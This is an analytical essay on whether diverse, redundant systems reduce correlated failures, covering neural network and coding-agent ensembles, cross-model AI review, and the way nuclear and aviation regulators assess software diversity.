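*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examines whether self-driving cars could rely on several neural networks that do the same job. The experiments used the much simpler tasks of recognising handwritten letters and sorting small photographs into ten categories.

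Gottschalk and colleagues trained the networks in pairs. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training images or separate halves of the dataset, whether the networks had the same architecture or one had an extra layer, and whether the networks' random starting weights were set by the same method or different methods. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

Only the data made a clear difference. Separate halves brought the error correlation φ down from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from about 0.73 to 0.65 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights moved it by about 0.01 at most. (One extra layer is a small change, so this says little about architectures that work in different ways.)

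The lower correlation didn't reduce joint failures, however, because the networks with separate data were also less accurate. The last column below applies the joint-failure formula to the published averages, comparing pairs that shared all three features with pairs that shared none:

| Task | What the pair shares | φ | Each network wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Everything | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% |
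| Letters | Nothing | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Photographs | Everything | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% |
| Photographs | Nothing | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% |

The drop in accuracy is odd. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on only half the data to keep the comparison fair. If so, a network should do equally well whether its partner learned from the same half or the other one. They don't explain the drop, so some of the fall in φ may come from weaker networks rather than from separate data.

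They also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how unsure the two networks were. When the pair shared nothing, φ for letters was only 0.27 in the most uncertain group but close to 1 in the most confident groups, where if one network was wrong the other almost always was too. The confident groups probably contain few errors, and some of those may be mislabelled images. But separate data made almost no difference in these groups, and people are most likely to trust two models that agree confidently.

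### Training networks not to share errors

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks jointly, with a penalty for shared errors. When one network gave a wrong answer, the penalty rose with the probability that the other network assigned to that answer. The penalty therefore targets cases where both networks give the same wrong answer, rather than all cases where both are wrong.

A moderate penalty helped a little. With no penalty, at least one network in a pair read the letter correctly 93.5% of the time. A penalty weight (λ) of 7.5 raised this by almost one percentage point and brought φ to about 0.5, but made each network slightly less accurate. With a weight of 200, φ fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

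With five networks, the cost was easier to see:

| Penalty weight (λ) | Average φ | Best and worst network | At least one of five right | At least three of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 0.67 | 91% and 91% | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 91% and 85% | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 91% and 39% | 93% | 64% |

At the highest penalty weight in the table, training kept one good network and made the other four worse. The unequal accuracies lower φ without improving the group's results. Another penalty, aimed directly at the correlation between errors, made φ negative but improved the group's results less than the penalty in the table did.

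An auditor who saw only φ would therefore prefer the group with a weight of 100, although its majority vote is far worse than that of five networks trained separately.

### Giving each network a different view

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained five networks to read three-dimensional handwritten digits, each network from a different angle. The average φ was about 0.25 without any penalty, the lowest they found for ordinary training. Adding a penalty brought no further benefit.

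On the digits, the five networks were right 75% of the time on average, and at least three of the five were right 82% of the time. For letters, where all five saw the same image, the figures were 91% and 92%. Voting helped much more when the views differed. But the digits came from a smaller dataset, the networks were less accurate on them, and the experimenters report no group that saw them from one angle. The different views probably explain some of the drop in correlation, but how much is unknown.

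### Data from a different source

Random halves of a dataset contain the same kinds of image. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared larger differences, using 82 models that label everyday photographs from a collection called ImageNet. They paired one standard model, ResNet-50, with others that differed from it in one of five ways:

- *Starting weights*: the same model, trained again from a new random start.
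- *Training settings*: the same architecture with, for example, a different learning rate.
- *Architecture*: a different design, trained on the same data for the same objective.
- *Objective*: a different training goal on the same data.
- *Dataset*: training on another large collection of images.

For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one model labelled correctly. To stop differences in ability from distorting the count, they mostly used models with accuracies between 74% and 78%. The count increased steadily through the list, from pairs with different starting weights to pairs trained on different datasets.

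The top of this ranking is hard to interpret because models trained on a different dataset often had a different objective as well, and the pairs with the fewest shared errors tended to differ in both. For example, CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with text from the web, while ResNet-50 learned from images with fixed labels. Only two models differed in objective alone. The experiment shows that changing the dataset and objective together reduces shared errors more than changing the architecture, but it can't separate the effects of dataset and objective.

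Combining models that differed in this way raised accuracy. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images and a version of ALIGN on 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. The same version of ALIGN also helped a more accurate model, raising its accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9% when the researchers combined the two.

CLIP also did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP's developers collected its images independently and in a very different way. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, different inputs were hard for the two models. Pairs of models with different architectures showed no such pattern across types of image.

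*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also suggests that using different algorithms can't make up for shared data. It compared several kinds of algorithm, including neural networks and decision-tree methods, on the same house-price data. All the error correlations were positive, partly because each model's error is measured against the same actual price, as in Spiro's forecasting study. But similar algorithms also had more similar errors, which shared prices alone wouldn't explain.

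### Nobody has tested separate text for language models

The image experiments suggest that training two language models on text from different sources would reduce their shared errors more than randomly splitting the same web pages between them. No published experiment appears to have tested this by pre-training language models on separate text and measuring whether their errors became less correlated.

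The closest work is *Double Trouble* (2026), which trains pairs of small models on English and one other language. The English documents are the same for both models in some pairs and separate in others. The paper compares the models' internal representations, in particular whether they place the same items close together. Two models can represent words differently and still give the same wrong answer, so this comparison can't show which differences in training reduce shared errors.

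A direct test would need at least three kinds of model pairs: models trained from different random starts on the same documents, models trained on random halves of one collection, and models trained on collections from different sources. Every model would need the same amount of training text, and the experimenters would have to report joint failures as well as φ. Otherwise they could mistake weaker models for more independent ones, as the results for small networks show.

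Researchers have tried a penalty for similarity in language models, but only inside a single model. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) adds several parallel streams of calculation to a model and trains them to differ. The paper reports 25.6% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Each training step took about four times as long, but the extra training used only 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of pre-training. A similar penalty might work between two separate models, but this result is not evidence about their joint failures, because the streams belong to one model and share most of what it has learned.

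### Coding agents that make the same mistake

Ron and colleagues varied the model, the surrounding software and the programming language. They kept the specification, the sample cases and the size of the acceptance test from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, but replaced the students with coding agents, which are language models equipped with software for writing, running and revising programs. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), and made one attempt with each of 69 combinations. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance test and went on to a trial with a million inputs.

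Of these, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and φ was exactly 1 for 121 of them, meaning that both programs failed on the same inputs and no others. The share of identical pairs depended only slightly on what the two programs had in common:

| Programs compared | Pairs | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |
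| Same programming language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different programming languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

Most of these failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. This is often the smallest circle that contains them, but if the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees, the smallest circle is the one whose diameter is the longest side. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through all three can be enormous, and a program may wrongly report that they don't fit.

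This mistake appeared in programs from several agent systems and in all three languages. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions look hard rather than ambiguous, since the required circle has only one correct size. A warning in the specification about triangles of this shape might have helped, but someone would first have had to notice the danger.

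#### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two of the three failed. The average was 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. They call this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Their published figures let us work out where the improvement came from. The figures fit a pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, apparently because of the circle mistake, and a separate pair fails together on 10 others. In that pattern, any group of three that contains at least two of the 18 will fail on all 419. There are 4,590 groups with exactly two of the 18 (153 possible pairs times 30 other programs) and 816 with three, for a total of 5,406.

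| Group of three | Number of groups | Failures per group |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the 18 | 5,406 | 419 |
| Both programs from the separate pair | 46 | 10 |
| All others | 11,844 | 0 |

The average is (5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99, which matches the published figure. The number of groups with no failures and the number of identical pairs also match. Of the 18 programs that fail on the 419 inputs, two also fail on other inputs. The remaining 16 make 120 identical pairs, and the pair with 10 failures makes one more.

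One of those two programs failed on 10,469 inputs, about 56% of all the failures by single programs. Two reliable programs can outvote it, which accounts for much of the benefit of voting. Without that program, the average single program would fail on about 173 inputs and the average group on about 123. Voting would then remove 29% of the failures, compared with 66% in the published result.

Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. A program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of failing on the 419 inputs, and a group of three that votes has a 31% chance.

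Choosing a better agent would have helped more. OpenAI's Codex wrote 11 of the 48 programs, and none of them failed on any of the million inputs. Three Codex programs would therefore have made no errors on those inputs, despite coming from the same company. But Ron and colleagues studied only one specification, so Codex may do worse on another task. They also asked each combination for only one program, and repeated attempts might produce different programs.

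### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A larger study gives a better comparison of these choices. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Each model wrote programs in five languages and from three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. It made five attempts at every combination.

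The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed three basic tests. They ran the rest on about ten ordinary tests and twenty edge cases per problem, such as the largest permitted input. The share of pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance would predict was 66% on the ordinary tests and 72% on the edge cases.

They then simulated majority votes and measured how much of the possible benefit each vote achieved:

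share of gain = (success rate of the vote − average success rate of its members) / (success rate expected under independence − average success rate of its members)

A program or vote succeeds on a problem only if it passes every test. The average success rate was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes among three programs and 0.91 for votes among five. Votes among three achieved 0.43 of the gain that independent programs would have given. Votes among five achieved 0.44, which implies that a vote among five independent programs would have reached a success rate of about 0.95.

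The result depended most on whether the programs came from the same model:

| Feature | All three programs share it | At least two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

All twelve models did better by this measure with other models than with more attempts of their own. For five programs from one model, the share fell to 0.24, so extra attempts by the same model added little.

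The calculation treats all tests for a problem as equally hard. Shared difficulty therefore lowers the share of gain even if the models' training has nothing in common, so the 0.44 doesn't measure the effect of shared training alone. Comparing 0.27 with 0.44 is more reliable, because both figures use the same method.

Some pairs of models worked much better together than others. Voting among three programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain, and voting among five achieved 0.69. One pair of small models did worse with five programs than a single program would have on average. A designer who picks models from two different vendors without measuring how well they work together could get either result.

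A larger share of the gain also doesn't guarantee a better system. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, had a success rate of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. None of the combinations did better than the best single model. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues got a different result with image models, perhaps because their combined systems gave more weight to the more confident model, whereas in a majority vote two weak programs can outvote a strong one.

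Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed for the same reason. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, and the programs used only totals such as the grid's size. Programs can therefore share a fault even when their failures on the test cases have a low correlation, and other inputs might make them fail together.

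The study used older and smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, on competition problems from 2021 or earlier. The strongest of these models had the most distinctive failures, so the study's averages may not apply to current frontier models. On multiple-choice questions, however, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers.

#### Asking the question in different ways

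The wording of a question can still matter, even though prompt style has a small effect. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), one model wrote three interpretations of a question, answered each, and took the majority answer. On yes-or-no questions, this consistently improved accuracy and often worked better than asking three different models.

Nogueira and colleagues changed the advice on how to solve a problem but not the problem itself. Rewording the question instead changes the model's input, a little like showing each network a digit from a different angle. It could correct errors that come from misreading one version of the question, but not errors that come from a fact the model has learned wrongly. The results also measure accuracy rather than shared errors, so the three-model groups may have done worse because they included a weaker model.

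### A fresh session or a different model

These coding experiments compare several attempts at the same task. For reviewing work, a simpler option than using a different model is to have the model that wrote the work review it in a new session, without the earlier conversation. Song compared this with review by outside models in the experiment with 150 planted errors.

Changing the reviewing model reduced the overlap in errors found more than starting a new session did. Overlap here is the number of errors found in both reviews divided by the number found in either. The writing model's reviews in a fresh session overlapped with its reviews in the original session by about 60%, close to the 62% overlap between two reviews in the original session. Its fresh reviews overlapped with reviews by outside models by 37% to 46%.

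The misses were still correlated. In the main comparison, a fresh review by the writing model found 56 errors, a review by GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have shared about 54 misses. These counts give a correlation between the reviewers' misses of φ = 0.31.

Much of that mixed pair's lead over two fresh reviews by the writing model may be due to a weak second review, since the writing model's other two fresh reviews found only 37 and 29 errors.

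The mixed pair found 4.1 percentage points more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, with a 95% interval from 2.1 points fewer to 10.3 points more, so using two different models may have helped by several points or not at all.

The type of work may also matter. On a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms, every outside reviewer of technical tutorials scored higher than the model that wrote them, but for code, the model that wrote it scored highest. Song suggests that a model may understand its own programming patterns better than an outsider does, but didn't test this.

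Problems with the records weaken all the comparisons with the writing model. Song excluded one set of the model's reviews because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and couldn't check the remaining sets against the model's original output. Language may also have affected the scores. The planted errors were in Korean texts, and the scoring program looked partly for Korean keywords. In the main comparison, 20 of the writing model's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of its correct findings.

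Song proposes a future experiment that varies the writer, the reviewer and the session separately. If two equally capable models each wrote half of the texts and reviewed all of them, the experiment could show whether an outside reviewer helps because it differs from the writer or only because it is more capable.

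## How do nuclear regulators judge diversity?

Researchers can test whether two AI models share errors by giving both thousands of questions and counting the errors they have in common. Nuclear regulators can't easily do the same for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may go years without a real emergency. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves such systems without measuring how often they fail together. Its reviewers assume that all copies of the same software fail at once, then ask whether the plant would still be safe.

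A nuclear reactor's protection system reads sensors and shuts down or cools the reactor when the readings become dangerous. Designers build several copies of the system, often four, so that the others keep working if a component in one burns out. But if every copy runs the same program, one unusual set of readings can trigger the same software error in all of them.

The NRC introduced its method in a 1979 assessment of the protection system for one reactor design. In 1994 it published a more general version, Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), prepared at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The report explains that shared failures were less of a worry in older analogue equipment because engineers could usually assume they would come from slow processes such as corrosion. A software error, however, can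 disable every copy at once.

In this field, "independence" usually means physical and electrical separation, with separate power supplies and no connection through which a fault could spread. Preckshot calls this "the beginning, not the end" of the problem, because fully separated computers can still contain the same mistake.

### Assume the failure and see whether the plant copes

The analysis has five steps:

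1. Divide the system into *blocks*. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures can't spread to other equipment, such as one computer. Two programs on the same computer normally belong to one block, because a fault in one can corrupt the other.
2. Decide which blocks to treat as identical. Two blocks count as identical unless a common failure is acceptably unlikely.
3. Assume that every block in an identical set fails at once, in all the copies of the system. The failed blocks produce the most harmful outputs that are credible, whatever their inputs.
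4. Assume that all other blocks work correctly, and calculate what happens to the plant in each accident that its designers must consider.
5. Repeat this for the next set of identical blocks.

For events that operators expect during a plant's life, such as losing outside power, the calculated radiation dose must stay within 10% of the legal limit. For serious accidents, it must stay within the full limit and the containment must hold. If the plant would exceed these limits, the designers must change the design or justify keeping it as it is.

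Preckshot considers it impossible to list every potential software error in any useful amount of time, and unnecessary because many different errors lead to the same harmful output.

Step 2 matters most, because it replaces the error correlation with a yes-or-no judgement. If a reviewer accepts two blocks as diverse, the analysis assumes that one works whenever the other fails. This is more optimistic than failure independence, under which the second block would still fail at its usual rate. In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, one program's failure raised the other's chance of failing to 43%. The NRC's method would assume that those two programs either always fail together or never do.

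The NRC has separate rules for random breakdowns, so it doesn't expect the second system's hardware to be perfect. But these steps don't measure how often design errors in two different systems coincide.

### Six kinds of difference

To decide whether two blocks are diverse, reviewers compare them on six attributes. Preckshot lists several differences under each and ranks them by their expected effect:

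| Attribute | Ranked most effective | Ranked least effective |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers and fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods or adding boron | Different response times |
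| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | The same quantity, read by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

Two of these rankings fit the experiments on AI systems. Using different programming languages made little difference to coding models. Gottschalk and colleagues' image networks had their least correlated errors when each was given a view of the digit from a different angle, which is a kind of signal diversity.

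Preckshot warns that different manufacturers don't guarantee different equipment, since two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under their own labels. Similarly, two software companies can sell models fine-tuned from the same base model. Preckshot also cites Knight and Leveson's experiment as "very sparse" evidence that different programmers too often make similar mistakes.

Reviewers have no formula for combining the six attributes. They can easily accept an analogue system as diverse from a digital one. For two digital systems, Preckshot suggests requiring different computers from different manufacturers, plus either different software or some difference in both function and signals. If one developer builds both on similar equipment, the systems would probably need different software and a difference in function or signals. In every case, the applicant has to document the argument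 that the systems are diverse.

### A score based on past practice

This left power companies unsure how much diversity the NRC would accept. According to the NRC's 2010 report *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007), the companies typically concluded from their analyses that human diversity carried the least regulatory uncertainty. Yet Preckshot had said that, of the six attributes, its importance was the hardest to assess.

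The 2010 report, written mainly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tried to settle how much diversity is enough. It groups acceptable designs into three families:

- **Strategy A** uses different technologies. Britain's Sizewell plant has a primary protection system that uses microprocessors and a secondary one that is analogue.
- **Strategy B** uses different approaches within one technology. At Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, the main system runs on conventional processors and the backup on programmable logic chips.
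- **Strategy C** uses different architectures within one approach, such as two makes of microprocessor. Most of the examples outside the nuclear industry are aircraft flight controls.

All three families also include other differences, such as separate design companies and different sensor signals. A design that matches none of them can still pass if its designers show that it gives comparable protection, and the report includes a scoring method to help with this comparison.

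The method splits equipment into two attributes, which makes seven in all, with 25 possible differences between them. Each difference has a weight, and so does each attribute:

score = sum over attributes of (attribute weight × sum of the weights of the differences present)

The weights for individual differences come from Preckshot's rankings. If an attribute has three possible differences, they receive 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 in ranked order, while four receive 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Different technologies count three times as much as different architectures only because one is first on a list of three and the other is last.

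Each attribute's weight is based on how often engineers had used it. The researchers examined 15 "strategies", which included designs for nuclear plants and railways as well as recommendations from regulators and researchers. For human diversity, which the report renames "life cycle", these strategies used the four listed differences 41 times out of a possible 60, giving a weight of 0.68.

A design's normalised score is its score divided by 2.71, the average score of the same 15 strategies. A design passes if its normalised score is at least 1.

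#### A worked example

Suppose a power company finds that its reactor could exceed safety limits if a large coolant pipe broke and the software in the reactor protection system failed. The company scores the existing system, then designs an analogue backup with equipment from another manufacturer. The backup detects the leak from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls coolant pressure.

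| Attribute | Weight | Existing system | Analogue backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Processing equipment | 0.64 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Function | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Life cycle (human) | 0.68 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Signal | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Logic (software) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 1.52 | 3.46 |
| Normalised score | | 0.56 | 1.28 |

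The existing system scores well below 1 and the backup well above it, but more than half of the backup's points come from differences that the scoring spreadsheet adds automatically. When the user selects "different technologies", the spreadsheet also gives credit for different companies, designers, testers, algorithms and several other differences. Without these points, the backup would score 0.57, almost the same as the existing system. The report tells users to remove any credit that doesn't apply, so the result depends on how carefully they check.

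#### Where the weights come from

The researchers did not use failure data to set any of these weights. They assumed that the attributes engineers use most often are the most effective, but engineers may also choose an attribute because it is cheap or because regulators expect it. The report justifies the rankings within each attribute mainly on the grounds that nobody had revised them in more than a decade.

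The choice of examples also favours diversity. The researchers left out a Czech nuclear plant that didn't rely on diversity to protect against common failures. They also left out the aircraft and space systems, partly because those industries had relied on mature development processes instead. If those systems were just as safe as the others, the weights wouldn't reflect it.

Because the pass mark is an average and the scores varied, at least one of the 15 strategies used to set it must fall below it. The report also gives three different values for the average: 271, 259 and 286 (after multiplying by 100). The worked example uses 271.

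As a check, the researchers scored two backup systems. A typical American backup shutdown system, a kind the NRC had already accepted, got 1.07. A proposed backup for a digital protection system, which the NRC had already concluded was diverse enough, got 1.24. The scores are consistent with the regulator's earlier judgements, but they can't show that designs with higher scores have fewer joint failures.

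### The NRC's 2024 guidance

The NRC itself doesn't rely on the score. *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (Branch Technical Position 7-19, revision 9, 2024) warns NRC reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only reason for accepting a design. Applicants don't have to follow the guidance, but they must explain how any alternative meets the regulations.

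The amount of analysis the NRC expects depends on what the system does. Systems whose failure could lead directly to an unacceptable accident, such as the one that shuts down the reactor, always need a detailed assessment of common-cause failures. For less important systems, such as the chiller that cools the control room, reviewers may accept a qualitative argument that a common-cause failure is unlikely. The least important systems don't need the detailed assessment if they aren't connected to anything more important and the plant can withstand their failure.

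For a system that needs a detailed assessment, an applicant can deal with a possible common failure in several ways:

| Approach | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Diversity within the system | Each diverse part can do the job alone, and the parts share no resources or engineering tools whose failure could disable both |
| Exhaustive testing | The system gives the right output for every possible combination and sequence of inputs |
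| Another technique | There is a sound technical basis, for example for a timer that works separately from the software and puts equipment in a safe state |
| A diverse backup | Another system or a human operator can act in time, and the same failure is unlikely to disable it |
| Acceptable consequences | The plant stays within its safety limits even if the failure happens |
| Low risk | The failure would add very little to the plant's calculated risk |

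The first three can remove a possible failure from further consideration. The others accept that it may happen.

Exhaustive testing is realistic only for very simple devices. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million input combinations and about a trillion sequences of two combinations. A language model has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs even if they are limited to ten-word questions from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so the NRC would not accept testing alone for such a model under this rule.

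The 1993 policy required an applicant to provide a diverse backup if a common failure could disable a safety function. The low-risk approach became available in 2023, when the NRC's commissioners approved a policy that also allows arguments based on the plant's overall risk. The simplest version again requires no estimate of how likely the software failure is, because it sets the probability to 1. If this adds less than one in a million to the annual chance of damage to the reactor core, and less than one in ten million to the annual chance of a large early release of radioactivity, the failure doesn't count as significant.

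Suppose an emergency needing the software occurs once in 10,000 years, and the remaining defences fail in one of every 1,000 such emergencies. If the software always failed, it would add about one in ten million to the yearly chance of core damage, which is well below the first limit. But this result depends on the estimate for the other defences. If they share a weakness with the software, the real risk could be much higher, so the NRC also requires the applicant to account for such dependencies.

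If a common-cause failure is significant and the applicant can't justify another way of dealing with it, the NRC requires a diverse backup. The backup doesn't have to meet the strictest nuclear standards, but it must be good enough to work when needed. Operators also normally need separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions.

These rules may change soon. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a 2025 executive order required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance. In July 2026, the NRC proposed a 553-page rule that would rewrite much of its licensing system.

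### Human diversity between two AI developers

Human diversity is the easiest of these attributes to apply to AI. For example, models from OpenAI and Anthropic draft and check reports in Microsoft's Critique. The models come from different companies, which is the top-ranked difference. The companies also have different designers, although several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and different in-house testers, although both have used the contractor Irregular.

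If the reviewer gives full credit for different companies, designers and testers, as in the worked example, the pair earns 0.48 points, which is 18% of the pass mark. Even with this generous scoring, two models wouldn't count as diverse just because rival companies made them.

The comparison captures some common causes. One company's misreading of its own safety policy, or a badly written instruction to its graders, need not affect the other company. Preckshot ranks different companies above different teams because management controls resources and culture. Two teams under the same manager might skip the same tests to meet a deadline.

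Comparing the people who designed each system misses much of what shapes a language model. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry caused faults in their programs, so it made sense to ask who the programmers were. But a language model can learn a false belief from a web page whose author works for neither developer, and a list of each company's designers would leave that author out.

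None of the 25 differences in the scoring method concerns training data. The NRC's 2024 rule about shared engineering tools is more relevant, since a reviewer could count a training environment as a shared tool if both developers bought it. But the reviewer would need to know about the purchase, which is often kept secret under the developers' contracts.

In Kohli's and Chen's studies, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies than between models from the same company. These results also give little support for putting different companies at the top of the list.

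Preckshot adds that diversity is different from quality. A company with little nuclear experience may bring a fresh approach but also make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid. Similarly, a weak AI reviewer from another company may bring a fresh approach but make basic errors that a stronger reviewer would avoid.

Separate teams may be more useful when they also do different jobs. The NRC's 2010 report describes Elektra, a signalling system that Alcatel built for Austria's railways. One channel works out what the signals and points should do, and the other checks whether each proposed action is safe. Different teams within Alcatel wrote the two programs from different specifications, with the checker's rules taken from the railway's operating regulations. Using two teams from one company would rank lower on human diversity than using two rival companies, but a mistake in one specification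 need not appear in the other. A company that uses one AI model to review another's work could similarly give the reviewer separately written rules instead of the first model's instructions.

The company could also assume the worst, as the NRC does. If one model proposes payments and another approves them, the company could assume that both accept the same fraudulent invoice and calculate how much it would lose. A fixed limit on each day's payments, enforced by ordinary software, would cap the loss even if nobody knew how often the two models fail together.

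## How does aircraft certification judge dissimilar software?

Aircraft regulators face the same problem as the NRC, because an airliner carries several flight control computers and the same software mistake can be in all of them. Like the NRC, they approve designs without measuring how often two programs fail together. But they also closely examine how engineers developed each program, and they don't normally accept a second program as a substitute for careful work on the first.

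### From one in a billion to shared mistakes

Regulators call a failure *catastrophic* if it would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. They set two requirements for such failures:

- *They must be extremely improbable.* Sassofia (2024), a training company, gives the European limit as an average of one in a billion per flight hour.
- *No single failure may cause one.* Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the American regulator, engineers should assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is.

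The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the first figure comes from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could kill people, each may cause at most one accident per billion hours.

The second requirement leads to redundancy, because even a very reliable computer isn't acceptable if its failure alone could crash the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft has two computers, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects both computers, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often.

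Software can easily cause redundant systems to fail together. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a study for the British defence ministry, describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its two navigation units had identical hardware and software. The backup shut down when a number grew too large for the program to handle, and the active unit then shut down for the same reason. In 2020, an Airbus A330 landing in Taipei lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously, and the crew stopped it about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without this problem.

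Regulators in the United States, Europe, Brazil and Canada disagreed about how much protection to demand against such mistakes. Their experts met from 2022 to 2025 to agree on an approach, which they set out in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. They expect developers to do two things:

- *Error minimisation* means developing the system carefully enough that few mistakes remain.
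- *Error tolerance* means designing it so that a remaining mistake doesn't cause a catastrophe.

The regulators want both, and neither replaces the other.

### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump breaks by counting broken pumps, but software mistakes don't develop through wear. The Certification Management Team explains that they are already in the design when regulators approve the aircraft, and that they have an effect only under particular conditions that the developers probably didn't anticipate. To calculate a failure rate, engineers would have to know how often those conditions occur.

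Regulators therefore ask for a level of care instead of a number. The main software standard is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, lets developers use another method if it is equally safe and the regulator approves it (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*). Software that could contribute to a catastrophe normally needs Level A, the most demanding level of development and checking.

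Airbus objected when a 2016 proposal appeared to treat these levels as safety objectives in themselves. EASA replied that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. The Certification Management Team tells manufacturers to leave numerical probabilities for development errors out of their fault trees, the diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes. An American military handbook that Ashmore and colleagues cite does call for a common mode failure probability of one in a billion, but it gives no detailed advice on preventing such failures.

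The one-in-a-billion calculation for a civil aircraft therefore covers random equipment failures. The argument about software errors rests instead on how the developers worked and how the system would contain one.

### What credit can a second program earn?

*Software Common Mode Failure Incidence*, a NASA presentation (Prokop, 2022), reproduces DO-178C's guidance on "multiple-version dissimilar software", another name for N-version programming. The degree of dissimilarity, and so the protection it gives, is "not usually measurable". Developers therefore usually add a second version as extra protection after meeting the normal verification objectives. They may do less verification than a single version would need only if the system safety assessment shows that the resulting potential loss of function is acceptable.

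Loss of function matters because two programs that disagree may have to shut down. Suppose each program gives a wrong output once in 10,000 hours, never at the same time as the other. A pair that shuts down whenever its programs disagree will never act on a wrong output, but it will shut down about twice in 10,000 hours. For a flight control system, both a wrong command and no command can be catastrophic.

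Independence can also lower the level of care that each program needs. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarises the rules in ARP4754A, an SAE guide to developing aircraft systems that has since been replaced by ARP4754B:

| Worst result of a failure | One item alone | Two independent items, first option | Two independent items, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Level A | One at A, the other at C or higher | Both at B |
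| Hazardous | Level B | One at B, the other at D or higher | Both at C |

In the first option, the second item may need a higher level if its own failure would have serious effects. The second option in effect treats two independent Level B programs as equal to one Level A program. This equivalence is a convention, since nobody has to show how often the two programs fail together.

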